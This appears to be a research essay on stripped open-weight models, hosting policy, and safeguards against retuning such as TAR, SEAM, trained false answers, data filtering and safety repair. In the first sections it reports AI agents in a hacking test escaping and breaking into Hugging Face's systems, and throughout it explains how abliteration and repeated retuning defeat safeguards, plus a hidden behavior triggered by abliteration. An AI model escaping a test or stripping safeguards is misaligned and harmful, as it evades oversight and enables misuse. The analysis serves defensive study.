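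Copies from strangers can also carry malware. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public models on the site in November 2026. The scan found only five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total, but the largest campaign targeted people looking for stripped models by disguising its malware as two "uncensored" ones.

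These problems make a careless user's stripped model worse than published experiments suggest, but they do little to stop someone who can run a few tests and pick a better copy.

### The case for publishing them

Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". He told NPR, in the report that WYSU republished, that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He expects existing power structures to become permanent if only governments and big companies have unrestricted models.

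According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), he also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. That may be true, but nobody can verify it, because the models run on private computers and Hugging Face doesn't publish who downloads them. At least some uses are legitimate. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who criticizes distributing these models freely, agrees that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

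Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism center, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan for violence with cheerful encouragement, and he worries about the effect on someone who has no other social connection. This is a reason to doubt the comparison with search engines, which return pages about bombs without encouraging anyone to build one.

Woodward concedes that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but objects that a site that offers stripped models to everyone also supplies people who wouldn't have made the effort. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and points out that publishers lose control of a model once they release it.

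Defenders of stripped models often argue that criminals can make their own. If so, security researchers can too, since they have at least as much skill. If a small stripped model were taken off a public site, a competent researcher could remake it in about half an hour of computing for about a dollar, so public copies can't be worth much more than that to experts. They make the most difference to people who lack the skill, and to anyone who wants a stripped version of a model as large as GLM-5.3. The dispute is about those two groups, and no one has measured how many of their members mean harm.

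Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn." According to 何, he would like researchers to look for a middle ground between models that developers fully control and models with almost no limits. Sokhansanj similarly suggests that people might feel less need for fully stripped models if they could adjust a model's limits to their own or their community's values. R1 1776 shows that a company can make such an adjustment for one set of subjects, but few hobbyists could assemble 40,000 prompts with good answers. Almost any hobbyist can download a model that refuses very little.

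### What hosting sites allow

Hugging Face's content policy bans material designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model stripped of its refusals wasn't necessarily designed for those purposes. It is therefore unclear whether the policy bans a general-purpose stripped model that writes malware on request.

The version of Hugging Face's content policy in force in October 2026 lets the company remove content, suspend accounts, and moderate other material case by case, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company has chosen to use these powers sparingly. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it said it would encourage users and publishers to settle conflicts themselves and would intervene only when necessary.

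In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had other stripped models on the site in November, including another version of GLM-5.3 that the creator says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another publisher's version was still available even though the publisher described it as built for offensive hacking and claimed that it had produced working malware in tests. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others.

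The company may have been responding to a complaint about one model, or may not have reviewed the rest. Either way, if moderators rely on publishers' descriptions, a publisher can easily evade a rule about what a model is designed for by deleting the word "offensive" without changing the weights.

Image models present the same problem. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 deepfake models there in December 2024, none of which mentioned consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later found dozens with explicit file names. Civitai's rules barred suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but didn't clearly bar the models that could make them, so publishers could advertise such a model with harmless pictures.

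Sites can enforce rules when they look for violations in advance. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for making sexual images of children and removing another 5 to 10 such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, although people who make them may share them elsewhere.

Civitai went further in May 2025, announcing a ban on models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users organized on Discord to save copies before the deadline. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. Others may have gone to private collections or smaller sites, where they are harder to count and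 harder for casual users to find.

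## Can developers train safeguards that survive retuning?

Developers can make safeguards harder to remove, but nobody has shown that trained refusals can withstand a determined attempt. Ordinary refusals can fail after a handful of training steps, each of which updates the model's weights using one batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best safeguards added after pretraining last several hundred steps when outside researchers test them, though their inventors often report much more. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has held up for longer, but it limits only what a model knows and doesn't protect its refusals. A Microsoft researcher has also tried letting people remove the refusals but making the model answer the previously refused questions incorrectly.

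### Rehearsing the attack

Ordinary safety tuning scores the model that the developer is about to release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, scored the model that an attacker would have after retuning it. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), looks for weights θ that minimize

λ₁ × average of *H*( attack(θ) ) + λ₂ × *R*(θ)

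attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attempt to retune it, and the average covers several kinds of attempt. *H* measures the retuned model's harmful abilities, *R* measures the released model's loss of ordinary ones, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. If the formula used *H*(θ) instead of *H*(attack(θ)), it would describe a model that is safe until someone changes it.

In each round, TAR copies the current weights and retunes the copy for 64 steps on harmful material. It then finds a change to the copy's weights that would lower the copy's *H* and makes the same change to the original weights. This is a shortcut, since an exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the original affects all 64 steps. The researchers ran 750 rounds to restrict hazardous knowledge and 100 to protect refusals.

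The choice of *H* mattered a great deal. Models trained to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible raised it only for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues therefore rewarded the copy for still finding every possible next word about equally likely after the simulated attack. This blocked the attacker's progress throughout the simulation. For refusals, *H* is the DPO loss. If the attack trains the copy to explain how to kill a person, TAR adjusts the original weights until the copy still prefers to refuse.

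On Llama 3 8B, TAR worked much better at keeping knowledge removed than at preserving refusals. The original model scored 70.5% on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The TAR version scored 28.1%, and an average of 35.2% after 26 retuning attacks, while the best competing safeguard let the score recover to 61.3%. The gain in the refusal experiment was small. After retuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

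The protected models also lost ordinary ability. The biology version's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 accounted for 7.8 points of that loss and lowered the average score after an attack by only 4.7 points.

Someone could still customize a TAR model for harmless purposes. After training on economics texts, the biology version answered 64.7% of economics questions correctly, up from 59.7%, and its score on the hazardous questions rose by only 2 points. But if a customer's data accidentally included restricted material, training on it could badly damage the model.

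### What rehearsal costs

The 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 steps of simulated attack, 96 times as many as in the 500-step attacks used in most of the tests. The ratio is rough because the amount of data per step can vary, but it shows why the method needs so much compute. A developer has to simulate the attack repeatedly to prepare for someone who will run it once. TAR also has to keep track of the original weights and the attacked copy at the same time, and the researchers used eight 80 GB A100 GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters.

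TAR benefits directly from cheaper training. Tamirisa and colleagues trained against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer simulations delayed the point at which a real attack began to work. They write that "compute can be exchanged for robustness." If the price of a training step halved, a developer could simulate attacks of 128 steps, or twice as many kinds of attack, on the same budget.

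The variety of rehearsed attacks seems to matter as much as their length. One type of attack broke early versions of TAR, bringing the biology score back to 58.7%. When the researchers added a short version of that attack to the rehearsals, the score after the full attack dropped to 29.7%. So developers can use TAR to help a model withstand attacks they know about, but the model remains vulnerable to attacks they haven't thought of.

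### Running the same attack again

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of retuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the TAR paper's attacks on the published model, using the original code. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to its level before TAR. They got similar results with RepNoise, a safeguard designed to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into noise.

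An attacker can keep the best run and throw the others away, so a safeguard's average performance is misleading. If an attack works with probability *p*, someone who tries it *n* times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker who repeats an attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten. Success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the chance that one attempt works. A safeguard that defeats four attacks in five therefore raises the average cost of success from $2.50 to $12.50.

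Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a software fault that overrode their seeds, so their test attacks presented examples in orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed it, TAR consistently resisted attacks for 500 steps, but its results varied at 1,000, and they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues' attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't refute the narrower claim. But they do show that this resistance offers little protection, because going from 500 steps to 1,000 is a minor expense on a model of this size.

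Slightly different training settings made the attack succeed reliably instead of occasionally. TAR was also much weaker against adapters than against full retuning in its own earlier tests. This is a serious gap because adapters are the cheapest and most common way to retune a model.

The format of a test can hide abilities that a model still has. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biology test in the standard format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format the model was built for. Its developers found that biology material had leaked into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and they fixed the problem in a second version. But that version gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

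Wider tests found much more damage than the general-knowledge score had suggested:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | With TAR (second version) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Writing code | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers, first test | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| Harmful answers, second test | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The last two rows show that TAR made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general while restricting its knowledge of one subject. A developer who looked only at multiple-choice scores would have missed both this and the model's near-total loss of mathematical ability.

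Qi and colleagues still see value in this work, which they compare to rating safes. One grade certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly limited claim, such as resistance to 500 steps of full retuning on one kind of data. They also think a safeguard could be useful even if it only stopped people from weakening refusals by accident, which is easier because those people aren't trying to get around it.

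### Making the model break

Another approach lets retuning proceed but makes it ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their version SEAM. It uses gradients, which give the direction in which training on some data would push the weights. SEAM adds this term to the training loss:

*L* = cos( *g*ₕ , *g*ₒ )

Here *g*ₕ is the gradient for harmful examples and *g*ₒ the gradient for ordinary ones. Their cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Minimizing the cosine during training pushes the gradients toward opposite directions, so that each step toward harmful answers also makes the model worse at everything else. A second term moves the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps, and a third trains it to refuse.

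Before any attack, Llama 2 7B trained with SEAM performed about as well as the original model. It averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original, and refused fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest (16%, down from 24%). Its harmfulness scores were low after weak attacks. The strongest attack cut its average on the general tests to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them. When a fifth of the retuning data was harmful, the original model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6% and the SEAM model's rose to 9.5%. The cosine term roughly tripled the training time, but the developer runs that training only once.

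Wang and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might find a way to gain harmful abilities while preserving ordinary ones. Abliteration turned out to do this, because it involves no training and so never follows the gradients that SEAM has rearranged. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, abliterated models with each safeguard and measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results before and after were:

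| Test | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

The paper summarizes the change across models of several sizes as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, although TAR started at 29% on HarmBench. Supplying the first words of a compliant reply, which doesn't change the weights, had a much smaller effect on the 8-billion-parameter models.

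These figures overstate what a single stripped model would do, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 edits and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. When they chose one edit in advance, the success rate for SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. With ten edits to choose from, the HarmBench figure rose to 93%, so an attacker would need only a few tries.

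TAR held up better than SEAM, and it might have done even better with full-length rehearsals, since Kuo and colleagues used only 4 to 16 steps. However, their paper gives two different HarmBench figures for the abliterated TAR model, 33% in the table and 77% elsewhere. TAR's advantage is clearest on BeaverTails, where the figures agree.

Kuo and colleagues also tried adding simulated abliteration to the training. This lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%, a modest gain against an attack that the developer had specifically trained the model to resist. As long as the knowledge remains in the model, attackers may find another way to reach it.

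### Wrong answers behind the refusals

TAR's refusal version and SEAM try to stop a retuned model from complying with harmful requests. In *Fool's Gold*, Microsoft's Russinovich (2026) instead assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals, and tries to make the stripped model's answers unusable. His models refuse hazardous requests when released, but if someone strips out the refusals, they give fluent, confident answers that get something important wrong.

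To train this behavior, Russinovich first strips the original model and collects its answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests. The stripped model then rewrites each answer, changing only one critical detail. He then trains the model to give the altered answers while the software simulates abliteration. Other terms in the loss keep the unstripped model's refusals and ordinary answers close to the original.

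The model still produces some usable answers after this stage, so a second stage applies DPO. Russinovich strips the current version, samples 16 answers to each request and has another model judge them. Each DPO pair has a wrong answer as the preferred response and a usable one as the rejected response.

Simulating abliteration during training can teach a model a behavior that stays almost completely hidden until someone removes its refusals. Russinovich trained one version of Qwen3-14B to begin its answers with a harmless marker word while abliteration was simulated, and another to do so under ordinary conditions. After actual abliteration, the first version's use of the marker rose from 0.55% to 99.98% of the time, while the second's fell from 78.31% to 0.14%.

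Russinovich tested eight models and stripped each defended version from scratch. The main measure was the share of answers with a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. Seven models passed, with fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of their answers. Qwen3.5-9B failed, with fatal flaws in 20%.

Even an undefended model makes such mistakes, so the increase matters more than the total:

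| Model | Fatal flaws, undefended | Fatal flaws, defended | Full procedures recovered from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | No valid result |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% | 37.5% (tentative) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% | No valid result |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% | No valid result |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 62.5% |

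A language model judged these answers, and a human expert who checked a sample agreed with 86% of its verdicts that an answer had a fatal flaw. The expert also found flaws in many answers that the judge had passed, especially those from undefended models. Correcting for these missed flaws cuts the estimated gains by about half, but they remain positive for the models the expert checked.

Training took about 30 hours for Gemma 4 31B. Russinovich doesn't state the hardware, so the cost is uncertain. Eight GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost $480, which is small next to a developer's other expenses.

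### How much a patient user can recover

The last column of the table shows the main limit. If 90% of answers have a fatal flaw, someone who asks the same question 64 times will get about six that don't, but must still work out which ones they are. Russinovich's strongest test combined the 64 answers by taking the most common value for each critical detail. This works if correct values recur while wrong ones vary, as happened with Qwen3.5-27B. The method recovered complete procedures for 15 of 24 requests.

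On Qwen3-14B it recovered only 2 of 24, partly because the model had learned to repeat the same wrong values. In a larger test on that model, the vote seemed decisive for 15 of 74 requests, but 10 of those 15 results contained a falsified detail. An attacker who could perfectly check each proposed value would have recovered 41.7% of the procedures. Few people planning harm can do that, and testing an answer in practice takes time and materials.

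Retuning can weaken the defense, depending on what the new data contains. In one test, Russinovich retuned the stripped Qwen3-14B on harmless material. The share of answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 42%, but the model still got 16% of critical details right because its answers had become vaguer, not more accurate. Training on another stripped model's unchecked answers raised the share of correct details to 38%, compared with about 52% for a stripped model that never had the defense. Training on deliberately falsified versions of those answers did not restore any accuracy.

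GRP-Obliteration, Microsoft's method for removing refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarded only compliance. At the larger of two training budgets, the model scored very well on compliance, but more than half of its answers still had fatal flaws.

The defense works only if it is in a model's first release. If the original weights are already public, people can strip those instead. The defense also does nothing against jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged and so don't bring out the false answers.

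### The risk of planting falsehoods

A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. In a sample of 448 answers, reviewers judged that 6.9% of those from defended models might increase the danger, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. A wrong detail could make an accident more likely and hurt people who had nothing to do with the request.

False answers would also reach people who use stripped models for harmless purposes. The damage extended beyond hazardous subjects. In gpt-oss-20b, specific wrong answers about ordinary laboratory procedures became about 5 percentage points more common even before anyone removed the refusals, and a chemist using the released model would have no reason to suspect this.

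Russinovich says any release should carry a warning that altered copies may confidently state falsehoods. The warning would protect honest users who read it, but it would also give attackers a reason to look for another model. He hasn't released any of the defended models and doesn't consider the method ready for deployment. A developer could also use the technique to hide misleading behavior for worse reasons, and users of open-weight models would have to trust that nobody had done so.

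### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All of these safeguards start from a model that has already learned something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent that learning by filtering the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them.

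The full filter works in two stages so that most documents take almost no computing power to check. A program first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen." Documents with at least two such terms, fewer than 10% of the total, go to a small classifier that checks whether the content is a concern. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour, and somewhat more at the usual price of those chips. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model.

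The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions in WMDP but about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards could withstand, but they left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it expensive and delicate.

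The difference makes sense because a filtered model has little hidden knowledge for retuning to expose, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

The computing needed to teach a model the missing knowledge isn't expensive. At the rates Huynh gives for an 8-billion-parameter model, training an adapter on 300 million tokens would cost about $27 on a rented A100, or about $130 on Tinker after its July price increase. Full retuning would cost more, and so would restoring all the missing knowledge, since the models still hadn't regained all of it after 300 million tokens. But Casper and colleagues estimate that even attacks lasting thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

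The text may be harder to get than the computing power. If none of it repeats, 300 million tokens is roughly 2,000 books' worth of relevant material. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is a serious obstacle. Getting enough text would be harder for knowledge that few people have written down than for material in ordinary textbooks.

An attacker might not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, reduced this problem. But none of the defenses they tested withstood retuning combined with supplied information. It is unclear how much a model that never learned a subject could do with search results on a long task. Human experts search their own fields better than novices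 do, and models that have learned a subject may likewise search it better than models that haven't.

The models were also small, and the researchers didn't train them to hold conversations or work as agents. Even the unfiltered version got only about half of the biology questions right. The experiment shows that filtering can remove knowledge at that level, but a larger model might infer more from whatever the filter missed.

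### Which abilities filtering can remove

Filtering works best on a broad technical subject that a model can do without. According to Casper and colleagues, it has produced lasting safeguards for whole areas of science, but not for narrower scientific topics or for behavior such as refusing requests. In tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss, one form of filtering was ineffective. The experiment in *Mark, Don't Erase* suggests that filtering may also make refusals less precise.

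Hacking is a particularly hard case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

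The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 if Moonshot had not left out the material, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. Most of the rest probably came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, so the company could prevent more of it only by making the model worse at skills its customers want.

Moonshot's 9.5-point reduction may not last, either. Anyone has been able to download the weights since November 4, and a model that programs this well may need little extra training to learn the missing material.

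### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Cheaper training lets developers rehearse more attacks, and lets attackers carry out longer ones. If both sides' costs fall by half, the ratio between them stays the same. The timing still favors the attacker. The cost of undoing a safeguard is

cost = *S* × *c*(*t*)

where *S* is the number of training steps needed and *c*(*t*) is the price of a step at the time of the attack. The developer fixes *S* on release, but *c* can keep falling. Suppose a safeguard costs $1,000 to undo today and the price of training halves every year. After three years it costs $125. To keep the cost above $1,000 for those three years, the developer would have to release a safeguard that costs $8,000 to undo at the start. Tinker's recent increase shows that prices don't always fall, but a published model stays available for as long as they take to do so.

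Even a perfect safeguard can raise an attacker's costs only so far. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost, because at that point they could train their own model without the safeguard. That limit falls as pretraining gets cheaper, and it can drop suddenly if another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker protection.

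Lower prices help developers who use TAR and Fool's Gold, because they can afford the computing power for longer rehearsals in TAR and more rounds of preference optimization in Fool's Gold, where early versions gave little protection against combining many answers. But the worst failures of TAR and SEAM came from kinds of attack that the developers hadn't included, so longer rehearsals of the same attacks wouldn't have prevented them. Developers also have to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, which limits how much they can strengthen a safeguard, however much computing they can afford.

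Filtering benefits much less from cheap post-training because it takes place before pretraining. Developers may not discover a mistake in the filter until the end of a long run, and correcting it can mean retraining the model from scratch. Attackers use post-training to put the knowledge back, so their costs fall directly. AI-generated training data could reduce those costs further if another available model has the knowledge and will output it. In Russinovich's repair experiment, another model's unchecked answers restored much of what his defense had removed, which suggests that this works to a degree. Filtering one model therefore protects less if a comparable unfiltered model is available.

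Safeguards might hold up better or worse in larger models, but there is little evidence either way. The TAR, SEAM and *Deep Ignorance* experiments all used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and Tamirisa and colleagues list scaling as an unsolved problem because of the computing required. Each training step costs an attacker more on a larger model, but the model may also learn from fewer examples, which would reduce the number of steps.

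### AI agents instead of expertise

Many of the remaining obstacles are a matter of skill. Inexperience accounted for most of what Anthropic spent on removing the refusals from GLM-5.3. An AI agent that knew the methods and could write and run the code might save a beginner much of that cost. Qi and colleagues also found the weaknesses by repeating attacks and adjusting settings, which an agent can do patiently, using a test score to check whether each change helped.

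An agent offered through an API may refuse such work, but a stripped open-weight agent generally won't. As open-weight agents get better at machine learning, safeguards will have to rely more on the cost of computing and data and less on the difficulty of the task.

An agent's skill at training models wouldn't necessarily help it recognize a false answer in chemistry or biology. Russinovich had GPT-4.1 choose among four answers from the stripped Qwen3-14B, and its choice was free of fatal flaws at most 18% of the time. With an earlier defended version of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same approach recovered about half as many such answers as from an undefended version. More knowledgeable models will presumably recognize false answers better, so a defense based on deception also weakens as AI improves.

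Developers can use the same agents to look for attacks before release and train the model against the successful ones. That would address TAR's main weakness, its reliance on attacks that a small research team thought of. But developers have to finish this search before they release the weights, and attackers can keep trying afterward as better agents appear.

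## Where do defenders gain from cheaper post-training?

Cheaper post-training helps defenders most when they control the model, or when the person who controls it wants it to refuse. A provider can keep correcting a model that it serves through an API, and a company can repair a customized model before customers use it. Developers can also strip the refusals from their own models to find out what an attacker would get, and give less restricted versions to security teams. None of this changes a copy that someone has already downloaded and stripped. Some developers also do little of this work even though they could afford to do more.

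### Correcting a model after release

Providers of API-served models can fix faults they learn about after release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many subjects, in two models with private weights, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers can retrain these models against those prompts, and every user then gets the corrected version. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep using it.

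Training such a fix is cheap. At Tinker's July 2026 price for Kimi K2.6, training on 50 million tokens a week would cost $11,440 a year, very little for a company that sells access to a trillion-parameter model. Testing each new version probably costs more than training it, because a change that stops one jailbreak can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

Providers can also train classifiers to screen requests and answers without changing the main model. The French company Mistral recently released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size. Businesses that host open-weight models can use it too.

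Screening can also block the people it is meant to protect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the safeguards on leading US models blocked requests to help investigate the breach, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

### Repairing a customized model

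A company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes may accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Guo and colleagues restored them with ten safety examples, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored them with one.

They chose the example from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal written by Llama 2. The search looks for the pair that, after training, minimizes

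*D*(original, repaired) on harmful requests + *D*(customized, repaired) on the customer's task

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models' predictions. The first term favors a repaired model that handles harmful requests as the original did, and the second favors one that keeps what it learned from the customer. The search picked a general question about getting around security checks, with a short refusal.

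The researchers damaged three models in several ways and then trained each on that one example. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers in two of the tests.

| Stage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Same model, repaired | 0.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
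| After harmless training on database queries | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Same model, repaired | 0.0% | 17.0% | 9.7% |

The models kept almost all of their new skill after the repair. Llama's score on database queries stayed at 98.3%, and the other two lost 0.2 points or less. Repairing Llama 2 7B took 0.02 GPU-hours (72 seconds), or about 4 cents at $2 an hour. That time probably doesn't include the search for the example, but other companies can reuse the one the researchers found. The method also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples, the service's minimum.

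One example is enough because different refusals change the model in much the same way. Twenty directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the weight changes from a refusal example, depending on the model. The changes from a single general refusal also overlapped heavily with the average for all 256 (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap). A narrower example worked less well. After training on a refusal about malware, a damaged Llama 2 still gave harmful answers to 16.4% of harmful requests, while the best general examples each reduced that to zero.

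Repair brings back roughly what the developer originally taught, so the repaired Mistral still gave harmful answers to about one request in six. All three repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals. As with Guo and colleagues' repairs, the models may have become too cautious, and the study's main measures don't count refusals of harmless requests.

### Screening the training data

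A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models can instead remove the examples that do the damage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each example by how much it would push the model away from refusing. They start with a simple measure of the model's inclination to refuse a harmful request:

*S* = *z*(refusal) − *z*(compliance)

Here *z* is the raw score that the model gives to a typical first word of a refusal or of a compliant answer. The score for a training example *x* is then

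score(*x*) = ∇*L*(*x*) · ∇*S*

The gradient ∇*L*(*x*) is the direction in the weights that makes the model worse at reproducing the example, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The gradient ∇*S* is the direction that makes the model more likely to refuse. If the two gradients point the same way, the score is high, and training on the example makes refusal less likely. The score can flag an example that passes a content filter but still weakens refusals.

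The provider first trains on all the customer's data and tests the result. If the model passes, the customer gets it and the provider doesn't need to score the data. If it fails, the provider scores every example, drops the worst, trains again from the original model and tests again. If several rounds don't produce a model that is both safe and useful, the provider rejects the job. The researchers tested this method by mixing different harmful data into ordinary datasets. In every test, fewer than 6% of harmful requests succeeded.

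Scoring takes about as much computing as one pass through the dataset. A job that normally takes three passes could therefore take about seven if it failed the first test: three for the first attempt, one for scoring and up to three for the second. A $20 job could then cost about $47. Most customers' data would pass the first test, so the average increase would be much smaller.

GradShield depends on an accurate safety test. Hu and colleagues leave out attacks designed to evade that test, such as training a model to misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. The repair in *Safety at One Shot* worked on such triggers, so a provider might want to use both methods.

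Both methods also need someone who wants the model to refuse, such as a provider that hosts its customers' models or a company willing to spend 4 cents on a repair. Someone who strips a model on their own computer will skip both.

### Stripping a model before release

Most of what a developer learns from testing an open-weight model's refusals stops applying once someone removes them. The developer can also remove the refusals before release and test how the model behaves without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025.

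In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers reduced an open-weight model's refusals to nearly 0% without hurting its general abilities, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in making known threats.

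On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. The additional training made little difference on the hacking tests, which the original model had never refused. The original model mostly failed them because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly. On simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that the retuned model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking.

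OpenAI may have underestimated a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist data, used simple tools and did no further pretraining.

OpenAI also based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on what other open-weight models could already do. On most biology tests, at least one of them did about as well as gpt-oss, so the release seemed to add little risk. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model scores 3 points above the last, ten releases raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

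Few developers could copy a million-dollar test, but a basic version is cheap. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from FAR.AI, provide software that strips a model and compares it with the original. They estimate

dangerous ability = accuracy on hazardous subjects × compliance rate

and call the difference before and after stripping the safety gap. In their main test, they retuned Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on 51 examples. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the stripped ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and stripping barely changed it.

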